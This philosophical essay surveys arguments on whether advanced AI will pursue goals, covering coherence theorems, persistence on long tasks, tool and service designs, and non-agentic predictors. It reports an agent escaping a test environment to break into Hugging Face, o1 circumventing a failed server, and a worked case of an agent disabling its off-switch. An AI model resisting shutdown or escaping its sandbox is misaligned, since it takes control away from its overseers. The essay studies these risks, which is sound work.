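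Russell also assumes in his proposed remedy that AI will pursue goals. As Carlsmith describes it, Russell wants AI systems that pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are.

Ngo states the premise explicitly. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of his essays, lists four premises in his own words, including that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans and that "Those AIs will be autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals." He then treats the second as an open question. Superintelligent AI might be even less focused on large-scale goals than we are, or people might build "tool AIs" that follow instructions well but have no goals of their own.

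He also has a good explanation of why the premise seems obvious. We earn and save money for later purposes, and can imagine doing it much better if we were more intelligent. But evolution also gave human beings a direct drive toward power, so it is hard to know how much of human ambition comes from reasoning about means and ends. People came to dominate the planet through many individuals inventing a slightly better tool or exploring a little further, without anyone following a plan that lasted centuries.

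Ngo thinks agency is a set of abilities that "won't arise without selection for it" during training, which amounts to rejecting the claim that capable AI must pursue goals. But he expects economic pressure to favor more agentic systems, so he argues for a weaker version of the premise.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gives the most detailed argument of this kind. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and these models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

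AlphaGo counts as a planner on this definition, but it isn't strategically aware because it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to promote its own objectives.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. All of them concern the period up to 2070:

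| Premise | Probability | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
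| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He therefore put the overall risk at about 5%, but warned that the numbers should be "held very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised it from 5% to more than 10%.

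Carlsmith argues for expecting agents mainly in the premise about incentives. He uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, there could be incentives to build APS systems because customers want agents, because training an agent is the cheapest way to get something else customers want, or because agency is hard to keep out of sophisticated systems.

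He gives the most weight to the usefulness of agents. If agents turned out not to be uniquely useful, he would find this "a substantial source of comfort". He treats the premise as a prediction and gives it a 20% chance of being false.

People may have strong incentives to build something and still not build it, just as most people don't print counterfeit money despite strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith claims that "some will" only in his fourth premise, which is about deployed systems. He also points out that people might build APS systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity.

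His numbers suggest how much the incentives matter to the rest of the argument. In an appendix he gives a shorter version without the premise about incentives, and lowers the probability of the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35%. Taken literally, these figures imply a probability x for that premise when incentives are weak:

0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x

This gives x = 0.15. On his figures, weak incentives would make APS systems less common and would also make unsafe ones much less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

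In another respect, Carlsmith's first two premises claim less than the pursuit premise. His planners need not have long-term or constant objectives, and their plans need not be about the outside world. A system that plans a single action can qualify. This makes it easier to believe that people will build APS systems, but harder to conclude from their being built that they will have goals for which power is useful. That conclusion depends largely on his later premises about systems that seek power in unintended ways.

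In 2021 he described existing AI systems as lacking agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and counted this as possible evidence that the economy might not need APS systems. The move toward general agents that Bengio and colleagues describe has since removed most of that evidence. It supports "some will" as far as agency goes, but it doesn't settle how far the agents' goals reach.

*Shorter version of report on existential risk*, Carlsmith's announcement of an abridgement, compares what people are building to "a second advanced species". The comparison makes the premise that AI will pursue goals seem easier to establish than it is. Every species we know of has evolved to survive and reproduce, so anyone who pictures advanced AI as a species already assumes that it has goals.

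### The missing half of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the premise in a chapter titled "Learning to Want". They contend that training an AI until it succeeds at difficult tasks will make it behave as though it wants things. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whom critics have accused of doing work that will destroy the world, complain that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and on "lengthy parables and analogies". Analogies are particularly risky here because, until recently, everything intelligent that people had met also pursued goals, so almost any familiar comparison will suggest that intelligence and goals go together.

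A contributor to the online debate about these arguments divides the case for risk into two claims. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the AI, which needs to be justified. The second is that a highly competent AI to which outcomes matter will seek things like survival and resources. Both are necessary. An AI whose only desire was to avoid planning ahead and act at random could satisfy that desire perfectly without seeking anything else.

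The contributor calls the lack of a reason to expect capable AI to pursue goals an important gap, and thinks people should focus on it rather than on what would follow if AI did pursue goals. This seems right. Omohundro includes goals in his definition, Russell assumes that someone has asked the AI to do something, and Bostrom's 2012 paper gives no reason.

People have offered three main kinds of argument to fill it:

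- The argument from rational consistency is that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so highly capable systems will come to act as if they were maximizing expected utility. If this were enough to make a system pursue goals, it would support something close to "must". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* replies that consistency is compatible with any behavior whatsoever.
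- The argument from capability is that some tasks are too hard for a system that doesn't pursue goals. This would also support "must", but only for systems that can do those tasks.
- The argument from incentives and training is that developers profit from agents, and that training for results tends to produce them. This can support "some will" or "most will by default". It can't support "must", because a law or a new training method could change what developers build.

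## Whether consistent preferences make a system pursue goals

Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they like better. Starting with an apple, they pay a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They have an apple again and three cents less, and after a hundred rounds they will have lost three dollars.

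This is a money pump, the simplest of the arguments from rational consistency, which people usually call coherence arguments. Each trade gives the fruit lover something they prefer, but no ranking of the three fruits matches all their preferences.

The trades are a loss only if the person cares just about the fruit and money they end up with, and not about how they got there. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris. Similarly, someone who enjoys swapping fruit has bought three swaps for three cents.

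### From avoiding losses to pursuing goals

Omohundro used this kind of reasoning when he argued that AI systems would become more like the rational agents of economic theory. Yudkowsky later argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to us. People have drawn a longer argument from such claims:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if maximizing expected utility can lose things it values for nothing.
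2. A very intelligent agent won't lose things that way, at least not in ways that people could predict, because it could predict them too.
3. So a very intelligent agent will act as if maximizing expected utility.
4. Anything that maximizes expected utility pursues goals, and so has reason to seek survival and resources.

Yudkowsky may not have intended step 4. Some readers think he meant only that expected utility is the right way to model an agent that pursues goals. That claim can't support the pursuit premise, because it applies only to agents that already pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who made the best-known objection to step 4, replied that many readers end up believing the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky meant it.

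The mathematics behind step 3 comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. The options the agent compares include lotteries, such as a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of nothing.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
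- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Shah suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, and infinitely many lotteries. If the agent meets the conditions, 100 numbers are enough to describe all its choices. But they can be any 100 numbers, so the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers.

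He also imagines an AI that can perfectly predict everything in a world without chance. It never has to choose between lotteries, so the conditions require little more than transitivity, meaning that an AI which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A sound risk argument should still work in such a world, but nobody could derive a catastrophe from transitivity.

### Whether every consistent agent has a utility function

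The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losing money, so step 1 needs a separate argument that anyone who breaks one of the four conditions can lose out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes this.

He notes that two other commonly cited theorems, Savage's and Bolker–Jeffrey, also connect conditions on preferences to expected utility without mentioning exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem identifies policies for which no alternative does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

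Thornley mainly questions completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it might still prefer neither. In that case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, so it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

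The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. So an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without acting as if it had a utility function.

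One critic called Thornley's title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. The critic also found completeness reasonable. Shah offered a small theorem: if a system can always put a price on switching from one possible world to another, and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that a system can have non-circular preferences without maximizing expected utility. Shah acknowledged that his theorem also assumes completeness, since the system can always name a price. Thornley seems right about what the cited theorems prove, and the dispute over his title is mostly about what to call them.

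Adam Bales takes a somewhat different view of money pumps, but he also rejects the simple argument that an AI must act as if it were maximizing expected utility to avoid exploitation. Neither philosopher's objection shows that advanced AI won't pursue goals. An agent that can't decide between an egg and an album still wants both, and might go to great lengths to get either.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

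Shah's objection, published in 2018, is more damaging to the pursuit premise, because it works even if every intelligent agent has complete preferences. He showed how to find a utility function for any behavior. A policy π specifies what a system will do after any series of events. For any policy, define a utility function over whole histories of the world:

u(h) = 1 if everything the system does in h is what π would have it do

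u(h) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can do better. So whatever a system does, it maximizes expected utility for some utility function.

A robot whose motors respond to a random number generator will twitch on the floor. It perfectly maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. If it breaks down after an hour, it maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to twitching for an hour and then breaking down.

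Shah originally added up the utility step by step, giving the system 1 each time it did what the policy required. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out that a system maximizing this total might not follow the policy. Suppose the policy is always to twitch, but twitching on the first step would knock the robot off a table and destroy it. Twitching immediately would earn 1, while keeping still for one step and then twitching ten times would earn 10. A maximizer would keep still on the first step, when the policy requires it to twitch.

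In the corrected version, a single deviation forfeits all later utility, so keeping still earns 0 and twitching is best. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed a process that never ends, in which case either version works.

A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to stay off the table and perhaps to stockpile spare parts. The random robot has no such reason, although it too counts as a maximizer. As Grace reconstructs Shah's reasoning, not all behavior threatens humanity, so a description that fits all behavior can't imply a threat.

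A superintelligent robot that only twitches is possible in principle, because it could have an excellent model of the world that never affected its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would want such a robot, and he doesn't think anyone would build one. This supports the pursuit premise because of what people want to build, not because of consistent preferences. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct, although it describes the issue as more complex than he did.

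### Trying to exclude the twitching robot

The construction depends on a utility function over whole histories, including the system's own actions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* instead allows only utility functions over the final state of the world, in a small model where each action fully determines the next state.

Suppose a system always picks A when it can reach A or B, B when it can reach B or C, and C when it can reach C or A. Let v be the value of a final state. If all these choices are best, then

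v(A) ≥ v(B) ≥ v(C) ≥ v(A)

so the three values must be equal. The system can't be maximizing anything unless it is indifferent between all three states. With this restriction, expected utility does rule out some behavior, at least for a system that prefers some final states to others.

The restriction leaves out some human preferences, because people care about more than final states. Someone might have the same house and savings whether they earned the money or stole it, and still care which they did. Shah's main answer, though, is that one needs a reason to expect an AI to have preferences about states of the world at all. If given such a reason, for example that people will want to build agents, he would accept that the AI will pursue goals. But the support for the pursuit premise would then come from that reason, not from the theorem.

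Another suggestion is that a system pursues goals if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximizer. A short program could predict a simple twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and then searched for the history with the highest utility for the robot would be much longer and no more accurate. But asking which move would win usually helps to predict a good chess program.

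This suggestion sensibly excludes the robot, but Shah thinks it proves too much as an argument for risk, because some of his relatives find it easiest to understand their laptops as pursuing goals, and they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The way someone finds it easiest to predict a system may depend on how little they know about it. Using the shortest accurate program as the test avoids most of that problem, but it doesn't show that highly capable systems will pass.

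The co-author who corrected Shah's construction also pointed out that nobody could build a machine with a completely arbitrary policy. If there are ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible series of observations after 100 steps, and a table listing them all would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real machines must follow more compact rules. But a system can follow a compact rule without having a goal about the world. Two examples are "twitch at random" and "answer each question as accurately as possible".

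### Grace's argument that consistency changes the odds

Grace accepts that a consistent creature could do anything, but argues that consistency still affects what advanced AI is likely to do. Smoking makes living to 100 less likely without making it impossible. Similarly, pressure toward consistency could make AI more likely to pursue goals, even though a consistent system could still just twitch.

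Her other reply is that a system can look consistent without being consistent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but we expect them to settle their disagreement and drive off. A twitching robot might likewise have conflicting preferences, and resolving the conflict could change what it does.

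Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership:

- It agrees to pay $5 a week for a basic membership.
- It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes.
- It accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening.

The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant has spent $1 a week, or $52 a year, more than the basic membership costs, and the user can't use anything the extra money buys. We could explain its choices by supposing that it likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has reason to change how it makes these decisions.

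Grace expects such changes to leave a system's preferences similar but less conflicted. Someone who values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. Systems with fewer conflicts should also waste less effort. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places won't get as far in any direction as either would alone. Grace therefore thinks consistency will usually make a system with preferences pursue goals more forcefully.

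She also argues that the pressure can't be overwhelming, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She isn't sure that an inconsistent creature should, by its own standards, want to become consistent. And if a creature has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, she says, coherence arguments "don't obviously even apply to it".

A later page by Grace for AI Impacts lists what would have to be true for an entity to make itself more consistent. The entity must detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to bother fixing it, be able to change its own preferences, and treat the loss as a reason to change them. The fruit lover might instead conclude that losing three cents was good, because they approved of every trade. According to the page, for all we know, the pressure to become more consistent is so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

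An owner may have reason to change even an AI whose preferences are consistent. Suppose an AI values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, which is odd but not contradictory. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change the AI. But that reason comes from the owner's preferences, and the owner may prefer an AI that buys nothing without asking.

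Grace's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah proved that consistency makes no difference. It supports the view that systems with weak or conflicting goals may come to pursue them more effectively. But she expects systems with something like preferences to "start out caring about much more normal things", such as money, points and clicks. Her argument therefore doesn't apply to a goal-free oracle.

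### Training and competition

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026 and argued that Shah's objection had missed the point. He gave the fruit example, then said that if training grades later outcomes, strategies that go around in circles will score poorly. Evolution has similarly selected against such strategies in animals, which mostly behave as if they rank what they want. A mind could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for a history full of circular trades, but Yudkowsky expects training to eliminate such preferences.

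Yudkowsky gave the example of the break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, reported on 22 July that an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark. Yudkowsky argued that an agent with arbitrary preferences about its own history would have been too incoherent to do this.

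This argument supports the pursuit premise much better than the theorems do. But it depends on how developers train AI, as the contributor who divided the case for risk into two claims pointed out in reply. Suppose a training program gives a delivery robot a point for each parcel it delivers in an hour. A robot that carries each parcel around the block before delivering it delivers 10, and one that goes straight to the door delivers 20, so training favors the second. If the program instead graded a system on the accuracy of its forecasts, it would penalize contradictory forecasts but wouldn't directly reward the system for getting a parcel delivered.

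Some participants in the debate call Yudkowsky's reasoning a coherence argument, while others use that term only for arguments about an agent's own preferences. Under the broader definition, some coherence arguments support the premise that AI will pursue goals, but only because they include a claim about training.

Competition might also favor consistency. The same contributor imagined a classroom stock market with pretend money, in which the pupils only want share prices to show funny numbers such as 666. The market would be full of easy ways to make money from them. Another participant replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently.

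That seems right, and it shows that competition can favor consistent handling of money even if nobody tries to be consistent. But a pupil who never trades won't run out of money. Competition removes those who waste the resources they need to keep competing, so its effect on an AI depends on whether the AI has to gather resources to stay in use. An oracle whose owner pays for its electricity doesn't have to, although the owner might replace it with a more profitable system.

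### What consistency adds to a goal

Consistency matters a good deal to a system that already cares about outcomes. Suppose an AI manages parcel deliveries from two depots and wants as many parcels as possible to arrive on time. It will spend $12 to get one more parcel delivered on time in the north, but refuses to spend $4 for the same result in the south. Moving $12 from north to south would make one northern parcel late but get three more southern parcels delivered on time, a net gain of two at no extra cost. If the AI wasted less, it would also be better at acting on any reason it had to avoid being switched off.

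Consistency might also strengthen a goal that controls only part of what a system does. One participant in the debate with Shah suggested that if at least part of a system pursues a goal, that part will tend to eliminate behavior that gets in its way. Shah thought this seemed right but said a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the system, for example that the part with the goal can change the other parts and they can't stop it. Under those conditions, a system that began with a weak interest in outcomes could end up pursuing them single-mindedly, so it matters whether training produces even a weak interest.

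Suppose a different AI applies each depot's spending rule but has no preference about how many parcels arrive. It makes the same choices the first AI made before the money moved, so it also delivers two fewer parcels than it could. A manager who wants parcels delivered would count that as waste and might change the rules. The AI has no such reason to change them, because by its own standards it has lost nothing. None of its preferences connects the northern parcels with the southern ones.

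## Whether great capability requires goal pursuit

A delivery system that only applies fixed spending rules may do well until a bridge closes. The longer and harder a task is, the more such surprises it contains, and the harder it is to write rules for them in advance. Some writers conclude that a system able to do very hard things must in some sense want things. Their argument is based on what a task requires, so it could apply even to a system that starts with no preferences.

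### Wanting as steering around obstacles

In 2023 some people thought that chatbots' apparent lack of desires counted against predictions of dangerous agents. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that AI was also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the lack of desires and the weakness at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact".

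He defines a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This definition improves on Armstrong's ice cream test because it excludes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which would stop at the first high ridge.

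The argument is roughly this:

1. Succeeding at a long task means getting the world into a particular state that is hard to reach.
2. Surprises will upset any plan for getting there.
3. A system that wanders off toward a new target after each surprise won't reach the state reliably.
4. So a system that does reach it reliably must keep returning to its target, which is all that "wanting" means here.

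Suppose a project contains 20 obstacles, any of which could end it. A system that gets past each one with probability 0.9 finishes the project only 12% of the time, because 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. With a probability of 0.99 per obstacle, it finishes 82% of the time. Regular success at long projects is therefore good evidence that a system overcomes obstacles very reliably.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some experimental support. It compares AI agents' scores on simple exercises, meant to measure traits such as persistence and adaptability, with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. One adaptability exercise, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, where 1 would be perfect. The results are preliminary, and they concern how agents behave during a task, not whether they care about anything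 after it ends.

Soares says his point seems almost tautological, which also makes it hard to disprove. If an AI wrote a long series of novels and showed no sign of desire, a defender could still say that it wanted to finish the novels. One commenter asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong and offered a rival prediction, that AIs will write books full of foreshadowing without having goals that carry over from one situation to another. Soares's definition doesn't exclude such an AI, so even if his argument is right, it doesn't settle whether an AI's goals will carry over.

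His second claim is that the target need not be the one people trained the system to pursue, though he admits giving even less argument for this. Humans were selected for having descendants, but they ended up with separate desires for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The invention of birth control made it clear that they had never been aiming at descendants as such. Soares expects AI to end up with a similar tangle of desires. If people then tried to shut the AI down, it would treat them as one more obstacle to get around.

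### From thermostats to curing aging

Yudkowsky and Soares make a fuller case in the "Learning to Want" chapter of their 2025 book. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's companion website, they describe the link as a tendency, saying that an AI with impressive enough abilities will probably come to want things. By "want" they again mean only that the AI reliably steers toward certain outcomes.

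*The Road to Wanting*, also on the website, explains how such steering could develop gradually. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to check it. Each time he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, up to forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. *The Road to Wanting* speculates that a beaver can treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and look for better twigs if the first ones break.

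Each of these steps toward flexible behavior helps an animal survive, so they could evolve one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares think training can reward the same steps in AI. They give the example of a driver who learns a street map instead of memorizing turns. Ten places have 90 routes from one to another, and the map covers all of them.

The driver example illustrates why planning works better than memorized rules more clearly than it illustrates wanting. Someone who knows the map is able to drive to any of the ten places and need not prefer one of them.

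How much persistence a task requires is partly a factual question, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer it cautiously. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without being strategic and persistent, and answer "Possibly", because some simple drug might work. They think curing cancer is more likely to require an AI that deeply understands human biology, though they aren't sure. They think curing aging would take a dogged, goal-oriented system. They also doubt that any mind could match humanity's achievements without tenacity, since "tenacious individuals and institutions" produced them. Including institutions weakens the point somewhat, because a laboratory can pursue a cure for fifty years even if none of its staff stays for more than five.

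Their main example from AI is OpenAI's o1 model, which found a way around a server that had failed to start during a computer security exercise. They stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, and conclude that driven behavior "comes automatically". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, the blogger cipher points out that in the book's own account, people prompted the model to hack a computer system. These observations can both be true, since training may have made o1 persistent while the prompt supplied the goal. In that case, the incident shows that o1 pursued a goal it was given, but not that it had goals of its own.

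### A month of battery research

Suppose a laboratory gives an AI system 30 days to find out why a new battery loses its charge in the cold.

| Days | Work | Surprise | What has to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Read earlier studies and list six possible causes | Two studies disagree | Nothing from one question to the next |
| 5–6 | Choose experiments | The cheapest one can't separate the likeliest causes | A record of what is still unknown |
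| 7–20 | Run the experiments | The cold chamber breaks on day 9 | The aim of finding the cause |
| 21–27 | Analyze the results | They fit two different causes | The same aim, and a record of what has failed |
| 28–30 | Write and correct the report | A reviewer finds a mistake | The aim of delivering a correct report |
| 31 onward | None | Someone throws the batteries away | Nothing |

Persistence matters most on day 9, when the chamber fails. Like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer, a system that only ran through a list of experiments would record meaningless readings from the warm chamber. To save the project, something has to notice the fault and then repair the chamber, borrow another or change the experiment.

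Even a clever plan written on day 1 couldn't fully replace this. If the month contains 20 surprises and each can turn out in three ways, a complete plan needs instructions for 3^20 cases, or about 3.5 billion. It is much easier to look at what has happened and plan again. But the same system doesn't have to do both the planning and the persisting. A manager could show the record to a program every morning, ask for the best next step and carry it out. The program could forget everything after each answer, and the project would still get past the broken chamber.

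The persistence also doesn't have to outlast the task. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a correct report by day 30 gains nothing by running after that, because nothing that happens later affects whether the report was correct.

During the month, however, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, like Russell's coffee robot, even though its goal ends with the task. Suppose that on day 9 it expects a 1% chance of being switched off on each of the remaining 21 days. Its chance of running until the end is 0.99^21, or about 81%. If being switched off would ruin the project and the agent is otherwise sure to succeed, disabling the switch raises its chance of success by 19 percentage points. A month is also long enough for the agent to do permanent damage.

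### Bostrom on tools that search

One response is to build tools instead of agents. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers software that just does what its programmers tell it, and argues that it may still be unsafe once it searches powerfully for solutions.

One danger is that the software finds a solution that fits the user's description but that the user never intended. Bostrom gives a real example in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search found a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. The search had no goal of building a radio, but tried many circuits and kept the ones that scored well.

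*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies similar reasoning to question-answering systems. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer could be a plan that included building an AI agent to do it. The plan is dangerous only if somebody follows it, but people who ask for a plan usually intend to follow it.

The other danger Bostrom describes is in the search itself. Sophisticated software would have to plan its search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. The plan most likely to find a solution might begin with getting more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the search. If the software carried out this plan, it would behave like an agent, although nobody had set out to build one.

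This second argument is a good reason not to rely on the word "tool", but it depends on what the software can do with its plans. A program that can only choose which calculation to run next cannot remove anyone. To become dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, it must compare plans that include events outside the computer and be able to carry them out. Even then, it would be looking for one solution within the time allowed, so its aim would end when the search ended.

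Producing a plan does not by itself count as pursuing the plan's goal, because a system that prints a plan and stops won't change course when the plan goes wrong.

### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very broad capability does not have to come in the form of an agent. It describes "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform a limited task, some of which develop new services. Together, these services could do anything a superintelligent agent could. Agents would be among their products, but no agent would need to be in charge of them.

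Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a superintelligent system can serve a small, short-term goal for which gaining resources or running for longer is useless. A translation system's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and making the system more intelligent doesn't enlarge that goal. It may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives to translate well, but this knowledge doesn't give it wider goals either. Thinking about anything unrelated to the translation would waste computing time, so developers who train the system hard for efficiency will tend to remove such thoughts.

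In the battery project, separate services could read the studies, propose causes, design experiments and look for mistakes, and people could approve the spending. None of the services would need to have a goal about what happens on day 30.

The obvious reply is that someone or something has to care whether the laboratory gets its answer. When the chamber breaks, a service that only analyzes readings has finished its job once it reports that they make no sense. Drexler answers that managing a project also consists of limited tasks, such as consulting users, choosing systems and monitoring quality. That seems right but incomplete, because someone or something must keep assigning these tasks until the laboratory has its answer. If people do this, the persistence comes from them, but if a program does it, the program and the services together meet Soares's definition of wanting.

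Drexler grants that a large network of services would show tendencies resembling Bostrom's five instrumental goals. Services that people find valuable stay in use and earn resources. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light, and compares them to those of an economy, which acquires resources without having a will. Drexler argues that it is circular to say the network would turn itself into an agent to pursue such goals more effectively, because it would already have to be an agent to do anything for that reason.

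This is a good answer to the claim that services must merge into an agent by their own choice, but it doesn't rule out people connecting services to make an agent. Drexler accepts that this could happen and gives the example of a learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid. Drexler also leaves open how many tasks are as self-contained as translation.

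Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that its model fit the reality of the time quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything expected. The model fits less well now that the leading companies are building general agents, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that capable systems must be built as agents, if limited services can do all the work.

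### Understanding without acting

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 Scientist AI proposal makes a different division, between a system that understands the world and whatever acts in it. They say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and preferences about what happens. Their proposal keeps the intelligence, tries to eliminate the preferences, and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

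They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities, but it does if its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory of earlier questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan between them.

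A system without goals could still help to choose experiments. Suppose a battery problem has six possible causes, all equally likely. An experiment that shows whether the cause is among the first three gives 1 bit of information on average. An experiment that tests a single cause gives only about 0.65 bits, because it usually leaves five causes possible. The system would suggest the first experiment more often, people would run it, and they would add the result to the data for the next round. This partly answers the worry that a system without goals couldn't decide which questions to investigate, since it can rank experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty.

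Bengio and colleagues admit that the ranking needs care, because one way to gain information is to tamper with its source. They also say that an oracle trying to maximize its long-run accuracy could have reason to make the world more predictable, so they want training to reward only a good explanation of fixed data. They warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. This exception is important because day 9 of the battery project calls for such a plan.

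Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply to the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments, look things up and adapt. They agree that something has to do this, but assign it to people or to a separate program whose rules people can inspect. That program queries the predictor and acts on the answers. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result.

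They also consider whether training might produce a scheming predictor by accident. To cause a serious disaster, they argue, a predictor would usually have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few possible predictors do that. Their main theorem has the form

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that are equally accurate by the training measure, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that R and C are small rests on plausibility arguments. The result also covers only the predictor, not an agent that someone builds around it.

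In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one reader objected that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Errors in its model of the world could then have the same effect as persistent goals, even if nobody had given it any. By the 2026 paper's reasoning, such errors would be dangerous only if they happened to line up, which is unlikely when nothing in training rewards them for doing so. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about goals arising by accident, but it does not show that a predictor trained this way would be good enough to cure aging, because the paper's guarantees of accuracy assume enough computing power and data.

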